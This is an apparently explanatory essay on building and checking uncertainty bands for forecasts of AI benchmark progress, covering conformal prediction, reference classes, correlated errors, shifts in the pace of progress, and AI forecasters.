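When the record holds nine to eighteen errors, the 90% band depends only on the largest one. If the MATH result had come out a day later, the largest error would have been 1.03 instead of 1.94, and the 90% band would have been 35–81%. The record may soon contain another error as large as 1.94, which would make the first look less like a fluke. If Todd's figure of 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro is right, the LEAP experts' error there is also +1.94.

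These bands extend equally far in both directions in log-odds. A forecaster can instead rank the signed errors and set each end separately, as Lee and Scholtes do with percentiles, so that the band also corrects for bias. This requires more data, with at least nineteen past errors needed to leave 5% of outcomes beyond each end.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% guarantee is an average over all the records of past errors a forecaster might have had. Any particular record can give a band that is too narrow, and this happens often when the record is short. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the true coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)a rounded down. With 1,000 errors, the true coverage of a 90% band is typically between 88% and 92%. With ten errors, there is a one-in-ten chance that it is below 79%.

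*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) demonstrates the same problem with synthetic data and concludes that, for small samples, the usual guarantee gives little information about the coverage a forecaster will actually get. The paper proposes choosing the rank differently so that the guarantee remains informative. To be 90% confident that the true coverage is at least 90%, a forecaster needs at least 22 past errors, even with a band as wide as the largest of them.

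The guarantee also holds only on average across different kinds of forecast. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that always succeeds for a group making up 90% of cases and always fails for the other 10%, which gives it exactly 90% coverage. A 90% band for AI benchmarks could have the right coverage overall and still miss every result in mathematics, if mathematics made up a tenth of the forecasts.

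### How many outcomes a coverage check needs

After publishing some bands, a forecaster can check whether the share of outcomes that fall inside them matches the intended coverage. With N independent outcomes and true coverage c, the standard error of the observed coverage is √(c(1 − c)/N). For a 90% band and 20 outcomes, this is 6.7 percentage points.

Checking a 90% band against 20 outcomes can easily give the wrong result. If the band's true coverage is 90%, it will still contain 16 or fewer of the outcomes about 13% of the time, and may look too narrow. If its true coverage is only 80%, it will contain 18 or more about a fifth of the time, and will look fine.

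The uncertainty is even greater when testing whether the method works, because the band's width was also estimated from a small sample. By Angelopoulos and Bates' formula, the observed coverage of a band set from ten errors and checked on 20 outcomes has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so coverage of 75% would not be surprising.

A survey with five benchmarks a year takes four years to collect 20 outcomes. Reducing the standard error to 3 points takes 100 outcomes, or 20 years. Checking a 50% or 70% band as well makes better use of the data, because more outcomes fall outside a narrower band and the result depends less on one or two extreme misses.

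### Combining the band with a stated range

The bands described so far have the same width in log-odds for every benchmark. Angelopoulos and Bates let the width vary with the forecasters' uncertainty by measuring past errors relative to the uncertainty the forecasters stated at the time.

For a group that has made ten past forecasts with 80% ranges, the conformal rule divides each forecast's error by the distance from the median to the end of the range on the side where the outcome fell. A ratio of 1 means the outcome was exactly at the end of the range. For an 80% band, the rule picks the ninth-smallest ratio. If that ratio is 2, the group's ranges should be twice as wide. With distances measured in log-odds, a new forecast of 60% with a stated range of 50–70% then gets a band of 40–78%.

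Unlike relabelling percentiles, this method can extend a band to scores that the original forecast treated as impossible. Angelopoulos and Bates also describe a version that moves both ends of the range outward by a fixed amount, based on how far past outcomes fell outside their forecast ranges. If past ranges were too wide, that amount is negative and the range shrinks.

How much the ranges need to be stretched varies a lot between groups. Ranges from respondents to the 2025 survey needed hardly any stretching for benchmarks but some for other subjects. On public concern about technology, for example, Epoch AI found that 73% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome. Hypermind's ranges needed far more stretching. A ratio from one group or kind of question is therefore a poor guide to another.

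Often a forecaster has a stated range but no record of how such ranges performed. A simple compromise is to average the two variances:

h² = w s² + (1 − w) e²,

where s is the standard deviation implied by the stated range, e is the RMSE of past errors, and w is the weight on the stated range. This is the variance of a mixture that trusts the stated range with probability w and the past errors otherwise, if both have the same centre.

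For the same stated range of 50–70%, s is about 0.33 in log-odds, because an 80% range on a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations each way. With e at 0.81 and equal weights, h is 0.62, and a band of one standard deviation each way runs from 45% to 74%. Ideally, the forecaster would set the weight by comparing the CRPS of the two sources on past forecasts. Ten errors are too few for that, so for now the forecaster must choose the weight by judgement and should publish it with the band.

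## Which past errors are comparable, and how many are independent?

The ten errors behind the band of 40–77% come from three rounds of forecasts on eight benchmarks. Anyone who puts that band around a new forecast assumes that the new error will resemble those ten. Forecasters call such a set a reference class. A class is more relevant if its errors all involve the same kind of quantity, horizon and forecaster as the new forecast, but each restriction leaves fewer errors.

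### Choosing the reference class

Suppose AI Digest's respondents forecast a score of 60% on a mathematics benchmark a year ahead. These are the bands of one RMSE from increasingly narrow reference classes:

| Errors used | Number | RMSE | Band around 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0.81 | 40–77% |
| Language-model benchmarks | 8 | 0.90 | 38–79% |
| Mathematics | 3 | 1.13 | 33–82% |
| Mathematics, same survey | 1 | 0.03 | 59–61% |

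The last class is the most relevant, but its only member is the FrontierMath forecast that happened to be almost exactly right, so it gives an absurdly narrow band. The three mathematics errors aren't a much better basis for a band, since the 2022 miss on MATH accounts for 98% of the sum of their squares.

A forecaster can instead keep all ten errors and give the less relevant ones less weight. Counting each error outside mathematics as half an error gives an RMSE of 0.89 and a band of 38–79%. The weight of one half is a guess, so the forecaster should choose it before looking at the errors.

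Errors at other horizons need rescaling. If shocks are independent from month to month and the trend is well known, errors grow with the square root of the horizon, as in Farmer and Lafond's formula. The LEAP experts' error of +0.42 on FrontierMath after five months would then correspond to about 0.65 after a year. By the same rule, their error for the end of 2027 should be about 2.4 times their error for the end of 2025, but it is already at least six times as large. This is only one benchmark, but it is a reason not to rescale short-horizon errors to horizons of several years.

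Whether past errors are comparable also depends on who made the forecasts. Steinhardt's RMSE for 2023 was less than half of Hypermind's on the same two benchmarks, so a band built from Hypermind's errors would have been far too wide for his forecasts.

A forecaster's record on one subject may not carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including the rise of chatbots and then agents, but most of its political and cultural forecasts did not. Uncertainty bands for AI regulation or public opinion would probably be too narrow if they were based on the scenario's technical errors.

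### How many errors are independent

One advance can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. When OpenAI announced o3, the best score rose from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 2% to about 25% on FrontierMath. Forecasters who hadn't expected such a model would have predicted too low a score on both for the same reason.

A standard formula shows how much information correlated errors contain. If n errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of r with each other, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent errors it would be σ²/n. So the n errors tell us as much about the average error as this number of independent ones:

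effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Number of errors | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the errors on twenty questions have a correlation of 0.5, the questions count as about two independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above two. In general, the effective number of questions cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

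The loss is smaller when estimating the width of a band. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the correlation between their squares is only r², so the twenty questions count as about 3.5 independent ones for estimating the RMSE.

The ten errors in the worked example are only weak evidence about the size of r. If each round had its own large shock, the average error would differ a lot between rounds. The averages are +0.58, +0.57 and +0.27, which are closer together than they would usually be if the errors were independent. This is mildly reassuring, but three rounds are too few to rule out a substantial correlation.

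If r is 0.5 within a round and zero between rounds, the ten errors count as only 4.3 independent ones, and the standard error of their average rises from 0.22 to 0.33. The average error of +0.45 is then only 1.4 standard errors from zero, which is much weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate progress.

Correlation also undermines the conformal rule that nine past errors are enough for a 90% band. The rule assumes that the past errors and the next one are interchangeable, which they aren't if the past errors share a shock that doesn't affect the next forecast. If all the errors in a round moved together, the forecaster would need nine rounds, or nine years of an annual survey.

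Adding forecasters doesn't add independent errors if they are all predicting the same outcomes. AI Digest's respondents and the LEAP experts both forecast FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which gives two errors but only one outcome. Todd found that forecasts from superforecasters, the public and AI experts were all too low over the same 18 months. Many of the same models surprised all three groups, so their errors are not three independent confirmations of a bias.

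A backtest can produce many errors, few of which are independent. An analyst with five years of monthly data can test a two-year forecast from 37 starting months, but forecasts that start a month apart share 23 of their 24 months. The five years contain only two and a half separate two-year periods.

### How benchmarks enter and leave the record

People who write forecasting questions look for benchmarks where scores are likely to change. A test that every model fails and no company is working on makes a dull question, so few forecasts cover such tests. The recorded errors therefore come mostly from tasks that labs are trying to improve on, and may be a poor guide to neglected tasks such as the Angry Birds game in the 2016 survey.

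Benchmarks also stop being informative once scores approach the top. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, uses MMLU as an example. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which many leading models clustered in the high 80s. From then on, a forecast of little change from the previous year would have had small errors, and a band based on those errors would be too narrow for a new benchmark with room to rise. The review finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so each may supply only one or two useful yearly errors.

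A fixed rule for which benchmarks to include would limit the selection bias. For example, the forecaster could include every benchmark on a public list whose best score is between 5% and 75% when the forecast is made. This wouldn't add neglected tasks to the record, but it would stop the forecaster from picking benchmarks by how interesting their results turned out to be.

The deadline is another arbitrary choice. The size and sign of the 2022 MATH error depend on a result published on the day of the deadline. Comparing each forecast with the best score on several dates around its deadline would show which errors depend on a single release.

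### Gaps and changes in the measurements

Some reference classes are nearly empty because few systems have the same measurements. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of these, 43 have training compute estimates and 26 have METR time horizons, but only seven have both.

All 35 systems with downloadable weights have a compute estimate, but none has a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. A forecaster who predicts time horizons from compute can therefore check the method on at most seven systems, none of them released in 2026.

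The audit also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. Costa squared each source's share of the results and added the squares, which gave 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the results are about as concentrated as if they had come equally from two sources, rather than from 16. If METR has misjudged how long its tasks take people, the mistake could affect all 52 results.

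Costa chose the systems partly for the planned analysis of compute and capability, so these percentages describe the audit's sample rather than all published evaluations. But METR's trend is also central to many published forecasts, and an error record made up mostly of time horizons would have the same weakness.

A new version of a benchmark can change the size of an error. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its original tasks and the revised set from January 2026. One doubling on the original version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the revised one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling time of seven months on the old scale would therefore become about 5.8 months on the new one, even though the AI systems were the same. Multiplying older errors, measured in doublings, by about 1.2 lets them be pooled with errors from the revised version.

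Seven systems are too few to estimate that factor precisely. Costa calculates that about 31 systems would be needed to reliably detect a 10% change of scale. Organisations that revise a benchmark could make past errors much more useful by running a few dozen old and new models on both versions.

A similar comparison supports measuring benchmark errors in log-odds. Six systems in the audit had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A difference between systems on MMLU corresponded to a difference on MMLU-Pro that was 0.98 times as large in log-odds, 1.31 times as large in percentage points and 1.98 times as large in logarithms. Errors on the two tests therefore seem roughly interchangeable in log-odds, although with only six systems the true log-odds factor could be anywhere from 0.79 to 1.16.

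### Short-run errors and distant milestones

The errors so far come from forecasts about a year ahead, but many people most want a band around the date of human-level AI. The reference class for that date contains only failures, because the only forecasts that can be scored yet are those that predicted it too early.

Sarma and colleagues, whose review was drafted mainly by language models and checked by human researchers, argue that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-run questions can still be badly calibrated on long-run ones. Whether a system will score above 90% on MMLU by a certain date is a precise question that can be settled soon after that date, while the question of when AI will reach general intelligence is vague and concerns a situation nobody has seen.

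One aim of the Persuasion Tournament was to test whether accurate short-run forecasters hold different views about the long run than less accurate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This means we can't settle the disagreement over long-run estimates by siding with the better short-run forecasters. Short-run skill may still be useful in the long run, since nobody knows yet which of the long-run estimates are right. The test was also not very sensitive, because the participants were all fairly good. Members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about ten times the gap between the best and worst groups within the tournament. The next questions resolve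 in 2030, which will allow a first check of forecasts made about eight years ahead.

Geopolitical forecasting has a longer record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and several co-authors scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where specialists had no short-run advantage. So short-run results gave some indication of long-run results, at least for events this slow and rare. Whether AI behaves like either subject is an open question.

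Sarma and colleagues put more trust in how forecasts have moved. They see a strong signal in the agreement between independent methods: surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all shifted towards earlier dates for general AI. But the methods may be far less independent than they look, because the people behind them all follow the same new AI models and benchmark results. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

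Short-run errors can still rule out long-run ranges that are too narrow. Suppose a forecast that extrapolates the trend in METR time horizons typically misses by 0.8 doublings after one year. If each year's error is independent, the typical error after five years is 0.8 × √5, or about 1.8 doublings, which is a factor of about 3.5. If the trend has the wrong slope and the forecast misses by the same amount in the same direction every year, the error is 4 doublings, a factor of 16. A forecaster who publishes a five-year range of plus or minus one doubling should explain why they expect the next five years to be so much easier to predict than the past year was.

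Intermediate results can count against the argument behind a long-run forecast. If a forecast of human-level AI in 2040 depends on slow progress in mathematics until 2030, the results of 2026 have already undermined it. Checking intermediate steps shows which long-run forecasts need revising, but it doesn't produce an uncertainty band for the final date.

### Could AI forecasters supply the missing errors?

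AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply, and they are now good at it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that language models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's benchmark of forecasting skill, in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

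The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, when the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions, and that adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Some of the questions also come with a market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they were shown, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar complaint, citing a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but a system that copies a market price only repeats the market's error and doesn't add an independent one to the record.

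Metaculus has professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

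AI progress itself seems to be an exception. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before it did. Some experts he spoke to doubt that there is a special problem with forecasting AI. But until AI forecasters have a track record on AI questions, their errors on elections or share prices are a poor basis for a band around a benchmark score.

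The quickest way to build that record would be to ask current models about past years, but they may already know the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways in which the future leaks into such a backtest:

- A question can give away its own answer. If someone in 2025 scores a forecast on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.
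- Searches restricted to old pages still reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.
- Models sometimes know about events after their official training cutoff.
- Models may have read human forecasts of the same question and be repeating them.

In one published dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew when they would be scored. Backtests on AI progress also leak information in another way, because a model's own abilities are evidence of how far AI had come by the time developers trained it. Errors from such backtests are likely to be too small, and any bands built from them too narrow.

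Live forecasts avoid these leaks, but many of their errors aren't independent. In early 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecasting on 297 scored questions. That could produce more than 50,000 forecasts, but only 297 outcomes, all within a few months.

The bots may also make the same mistakes as each other. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula for the effective number, and adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that above 1.3.

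Part of that correlation comes from how Spiro measured error, not from shared mistakes in reasoning. Each error is the probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if they worked independently. Leaked answers don't explain the correlation. All three models were confident and right on 27% of the questions, which suggests that they knew the answers, but the correlation stayed at 0.78 without those questions. The cause hardly matters for setting a band, since a second model that misses when the first one does adds little information.

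AI forecasters could still add many more errors to the record. A human survey covers perhaps five benchmarks a year, while the same AI system could forecast 200 of them every month, at every horizon from one month to several years. This would show how errors grow with the horizon and how they differ between mathematics, programming and robotics, which ten errors are too few to show. It would also allow a proper estimate of the correlation between benchmarks. If that correlation were 0.3, the 200 outcomes in a year would count as 3.3 independent ones for measuring the average error.

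## Do past errors still apply when the pace of progress changes?

Any band based on past forecasting errors assumes that future errors will resemble them. AI progress may well be non-stationary, meaning that its behaviour changes over time. If the pace has changed since people made the recorded forecasts, the errors in those forecasts may be a poor guide to next year's errors. The band would then be most likely to fail during unusually fast progress, when people most need it.

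A change of pace can affect forecast errors in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction:

| What changes | Effect on the errors | A band from old errors is |
|---|---|---|
| The trend gets steeper | Forecasts are too low, by more each month, until forecasters notice | Too low |
| Results become more variable | Errors grow in both directions | Too narrow |
| Forecasters learn from their misses | Errors shrink | Too wide |
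| AI speeds up AI research | Forecasts are too low by more each year | Too low, year after year |

AI-driven acceleration is the most serious case. Suppose forecasters always predict that scores will rise as much as they did the year before, but the actual rise doubles every year. If scores rise by 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of log-odds over four years, the forecasts for the last three years miss by 1, 2 and 4. Each error is larger than all the earlier ones. A band that extends above and below the forecast by the largest past error would therefore miss every time, although it should contain about 91% of outcomes when it is based on ten past errors that are interchangeable with the new one.

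### How much the trend has changed

The clearest evidence of a steeper trend comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version, in larger units, of the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks. The analysts fitted both a straight line and a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025.

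The bend fitted best at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the analysts used two criteria that penalise extra complexity. Both favoured the bend, one by a factor of 13.5 and the other by 5.7. When they resampled the data, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The trend probably got steeper, but 17 models are too few to estimate precisely by how much.

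The analysis that found the bend didn't compare it with a smooth upward curve, which would imply that progress is still accelerating. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, judging each by how well it predicted later results. A single straight line did worse on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR time horizons and a set of maths benchmarks. Two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so it's still unclear from this test whether progress will keep accelerating.

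The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

The date of the bend is also less informative than it looks. Its 90% interval ends in August 2024, the month before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The one-off jump may explain the early date, because a line that can bend but not jump has to start bending early to reach the later scores.

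A forecaster who kept extending the old trend line after the slope changed would have been about 7 points too low after one year and 14 after two. About 90% of record-setting models should fall within roughly 3 points of the newer trend line, so within a year an unnoticed change of slope causes a larger error than ordinary scatter.

A forecast halfway between the two slopes, like many of Todd's in early 2025, would predict a rise of 11.9 points a year. If both slopes are equally likely, the midpoint minimizes expected squared error, but it will be off by about 3.6 points after a year whichever slope holds. A band around it therefore has to extend at least that far on each side. Todd adds that he also gave too little weight to the chance of further acceleration.

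Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling of the pace of progress and found that their method typically detected it within two to three months. But the method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If the pace really doubles in one period out of ten, and the method always detects it, more than three-quarters of its alarms will be false. On the real data, the method found a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below the threshold of 2 for a detection.

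So far, the steeper trend hasn't clearly made forecasts worse. The RMSE of the benchmark forecasts was 1.00 in log-odds for June 2022, 0.65 for June 2023 and 0.65 for the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because the forecasters and benchmarks differed between rounds, but errors were no larger after the change than before it. Forecasters may have learned about as quickly as the pace increased, though the 2026 results will be a harder test.

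### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Until the summer of 2026, the index showed little sign of continuing acceleration. Epoch AI found that the record score had risen along a roughly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If AI had been increasingly speeding up its own development, the line should have curved upwards.

The autumn results were higher. The same line, fitted to data from before September 2026, gave a central value of 168.0 for 12 November and a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. That is about six points above the line, or five months ahead of the trend, but just inside the interval. A single result is weak evidence of another change in the trend.

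It could also mean that progress is coming in larger steps. Fable 5.2 raised the previous record of 169 by 5 points, while the twelve steps between September 2024 and June 2026 averaged 2.2 points. If companies release bigger improvements less often, the score on any fixed date becomes harder to predict, even if the long-run trend stays the same.

AI companies' reports conflict on how much AI speeds up research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.85 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, have to check the results, and still wait for experiments to run.

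METR's estimate for Anthropic is higher, at about twice the historical rate of progress, but very uncertain. Its time horizon measurements are less dramatic. In November 2026 METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That falls between its January estimates of 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024, so it doesn't show that growth in time horizons sped up again during the year.

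Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. A month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the effect appeared very recently or he meant something that the company's measurements don't capture.

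High benchmark scores also don't mean that AI can do all of a researcher's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI's work differs from training models, though, so AI could still be speeding up parts of model training at the large labs.

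Together, the reports are compatible with anything from almost no speed-up to roughly a doubling of the pace. None shows the pace doubling every year, as in the example where the band always fails. But a one-off doubling in 2027 is a real possibility, and a forecaster needs a way to allow for it.

### Using only recent errors

The simplest response to a change in the pace of progress is to drop old errors. The Federal Reserve does this by using only the last twenty years of errors, but AI forecasters have far fewer old errors to drop.

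Six of the ten benchmark errors are from 2023 and 2025. Using only those six gives an RMSE of 0.65, which narrows the band around a forecast of 60% from 40–77% to 44–74%. The band narrows because the window leaves out the 2022 miss on MATH, the largest error in the record. In the following year, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 40.7% to 94%. A rolling window helps if recent errors predict the next one better than older errors do, but it can also discard the only evidence of how large an error can be.

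A less drastic option is to keep the old errors but give them less weight. If the weight halves every two years, errors from 2025 get a weight of 1, those from 2023 get 0.5 and those from 2022 get 0.35. The RMSE is then 0.74 and the band is 42–76%.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use such weights in conformal prediction. The forecaster ranks the past errors by size and adds up their weights, starting with the smallest error. The forecaster also includes the unknown next error, giving it a weight of 1 and treating it as infinitely large. The width of the band is the error at which the running total reaches the required share of all the weight.

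A finite 90% band therefore needs past errors whose weights add up to at least nine. The weights in this example add up to only 6.4, so a finite band's target coverage can be at most about 87%. With ten errors, almost any useful amount of down-weighting makes a 90% band infinite.

Barber and colleagues also prove how much coverage such a band can lose if the past errors and the next one are not interchangeable:

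coverage ≥ 1 − a − Σ vᵢdᵢ.

Here, a is the permitted miss rate, and vᵢ is the weight of past error i divided by the total weight, which includes a weight of 1 for the next error. The distance dᵢ measures how much the probabilities of the whole set of errors would change if error i and the next error swapped places. It is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the distributions before and after the swap do not overlap.

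Suppose the ten errors behind an 80% band are independent, the four from 2025 come from the same distribution as the next error, and the six older ones are irrelevant (a distance of 1). The older errors hold 33% of the weight, so the band's guaranteed coverage falls from 80% to 47%. Without down-weighting, they would hold 55%, and the guaranteed coverage would fall to 25%. If the 2025 errors are irrelevant too, the band has no guaranteed coverage.

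These are worst cases, and actual coverage could be much better. But nobody knows the distances, and estimating them would take many errors from the new period, which forecasters don't have just after a change. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that fixed weights don't harm the coverage guarantee if the errors turn out to be interchangeable. However, the weighted band depends on fewer errors and is often wider.

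Giving recent errors more weight works well when there is enough data. Barber and colleagues simulated series of 2,000 observations with two sudden changes. Ordinary 90% conformal bands contained 83.5% of outcomes, and weighted bands contained 88.4%. When they also gave recent data more weight in the forecasting model, coverage rose to 90.6% and the average width fell from 6.83 to 4.13. Improving the forecast helped more than adjusting the band around it, which is a good reason to fit AI trends to recent data.

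When forecasters adjust quickly to a change, bands based on their past errors can be too wide. In the same simulation, the updated model was accurate again soon after each change, but the bands still used some errors from before the change and were too wide for a while.

The results depend on having hundreds of observations between changes. In the simulation, each observation was weighted 1% less than the one after it. With those weights, it takes about 300 observations after a sudden change before the loss of coverage is guaranteed to be below 5 percentage points. By comparison, the 2025 survey added only four errors to the AI record.

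### Widening the band after a miss

Instead of guessing how much the past differs from the present, a forecaster can let the misses themselves adjust the band. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a rule that changes the target miss rate after every outcome:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g(a − miss).

The long-run target miss rate a might be 0.1, for 90% coverage, and a(t) is the miss rate used to set band t. "Miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the band and 0 if it fell inside. The step size g controls how strongly the rule reacts.

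With g = 0.05 and a starting value of 0.1, a miss lowers a(t) to 0.055, which raises the next band's target coverage to 94.5%. An outcome inside the band raises a(t) by 0.005. Nine outcomes inside the band therefore cancel one miss, which is the right ratio for a 90% band.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, over T rounds, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (Tg).

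They need no assumptions about how the outcomes arise, so the result holds even through an abrupt acceleration. But it takes many rounds to be useful:

| Rounds | Largest possible gap between the miss rate and the 10% target, according to the bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 |
| 22 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 |

A miss rate is between 0 and 1, so it can't differ from a 10% target by more than 0.9. With ten yearly rounds, the upper bound on that difference is 1.9, which guarantees nothing. The bound doesn't rule out any miss rate until there are 22 yearly rounds. With 1,000 rounds, the miss rate must be within 1.9 percentage points of the target.

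A larger step tightens the bound but makes the bands less useful. With g = 0.5, the bound after ten rounds is 0.28, but a single miss lowers a(t) from 0.1 to −0.35, and the rule makes the band infinitely wide whenever a(t) is negative. For a benchmark, that means a band from 0 to 100% for the next seven years.

Even with the smaller step, the first miss would widen the band to 0 to 100% if there were only ten or eleven past errors. An ordinary conformal band at 94.5% needs at least 18 past errors to be finite.

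The guarantee also doesn't ensure correct coverage in any particular year. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee because coverage is correct only on average over the whole series. A forecaster's bands could miss every outcome during a year of rapid progress and still meet the guarantee by covering more outcomes in slower years.

The method works well where outcomes arrive quickly. Gibbs and Candès applied it to daily share-price volatility and to votes in about 3,000 American counties on election night. Bands with a fixed target failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive bands stayed close to 90% coverage. Gibbs and Candès chose to display Fannie Mae and three other shares because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method also worked on the other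 eight shares they examined.

AI systems that forecast hundreds of benchmarks a month could supply 1,000 rounds within a year. The bound doesn't assume that errors are independent, so it would hold even if many of them were correlated. But it requires each outcome to be known before the next band is set. Year-ahead forecasts don't meet this condition, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed and batched outcomes as an open problem. For now, the method suits a series of short-term forecasts better than an annual survey.

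Their experiments also suggest a simpler improvement, dividing each error by the volatility that the model had predicted, which made coverage much steadier. An AI forecaster could similarly divide each error by the rise in score that people had expected. In the 2025 survey, the RMSE of these ratios was 0.56 for the four benchmarks scored in percentages, so a typical error was a little over half the expected rise. A forecast of a 2-unit rise in log-odds would then get a band of ±1.1, compared with ±0.65 from the unscaled errors. The band widens when forecasters expect faster progress, but not when the acceleration surprises them.

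### How large a break the record can absorb

Past forecasting errors still have some use when the trend changes, because they include cases where the pace of progress surprised forecasters.

In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts for those four benchmarks implied an average rise of 1.1 units of log-odds over the year. If scores rise twice as fast as people expect, the error is therefore about +1.1. The next table compares such errors with the two bands computed from the record of ten, the one-RMSE band of ±0.81 and the 90% band of ±1.94:

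| Actual pace compared with the forecast | Error in log-odds | Inside ±0.81? | Inside ±1.94? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | +0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 times | +1.1 | No | Yes |
| 2.5 times | +1.65 | No | Yes |
| 3 times | +2.2 | No | No |

The narrower band covers progress up to about 1.7 times the forecast pace, and the wider one covers up to about 2.7 times. The wider band covers a doubling because the record of past errors includes MATH in 2022. Forecasters expected that score to rise by 0.67 units, but it rose by 2.6, almost four times as much.

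FrontierMath's best score by September 2026 was 94%, right at the top of the 90% band. A forecast that assumed a typical rise of 1.1 in log-odds from the starting score of 40.7% would have been 68%, with the band ending at 94%.

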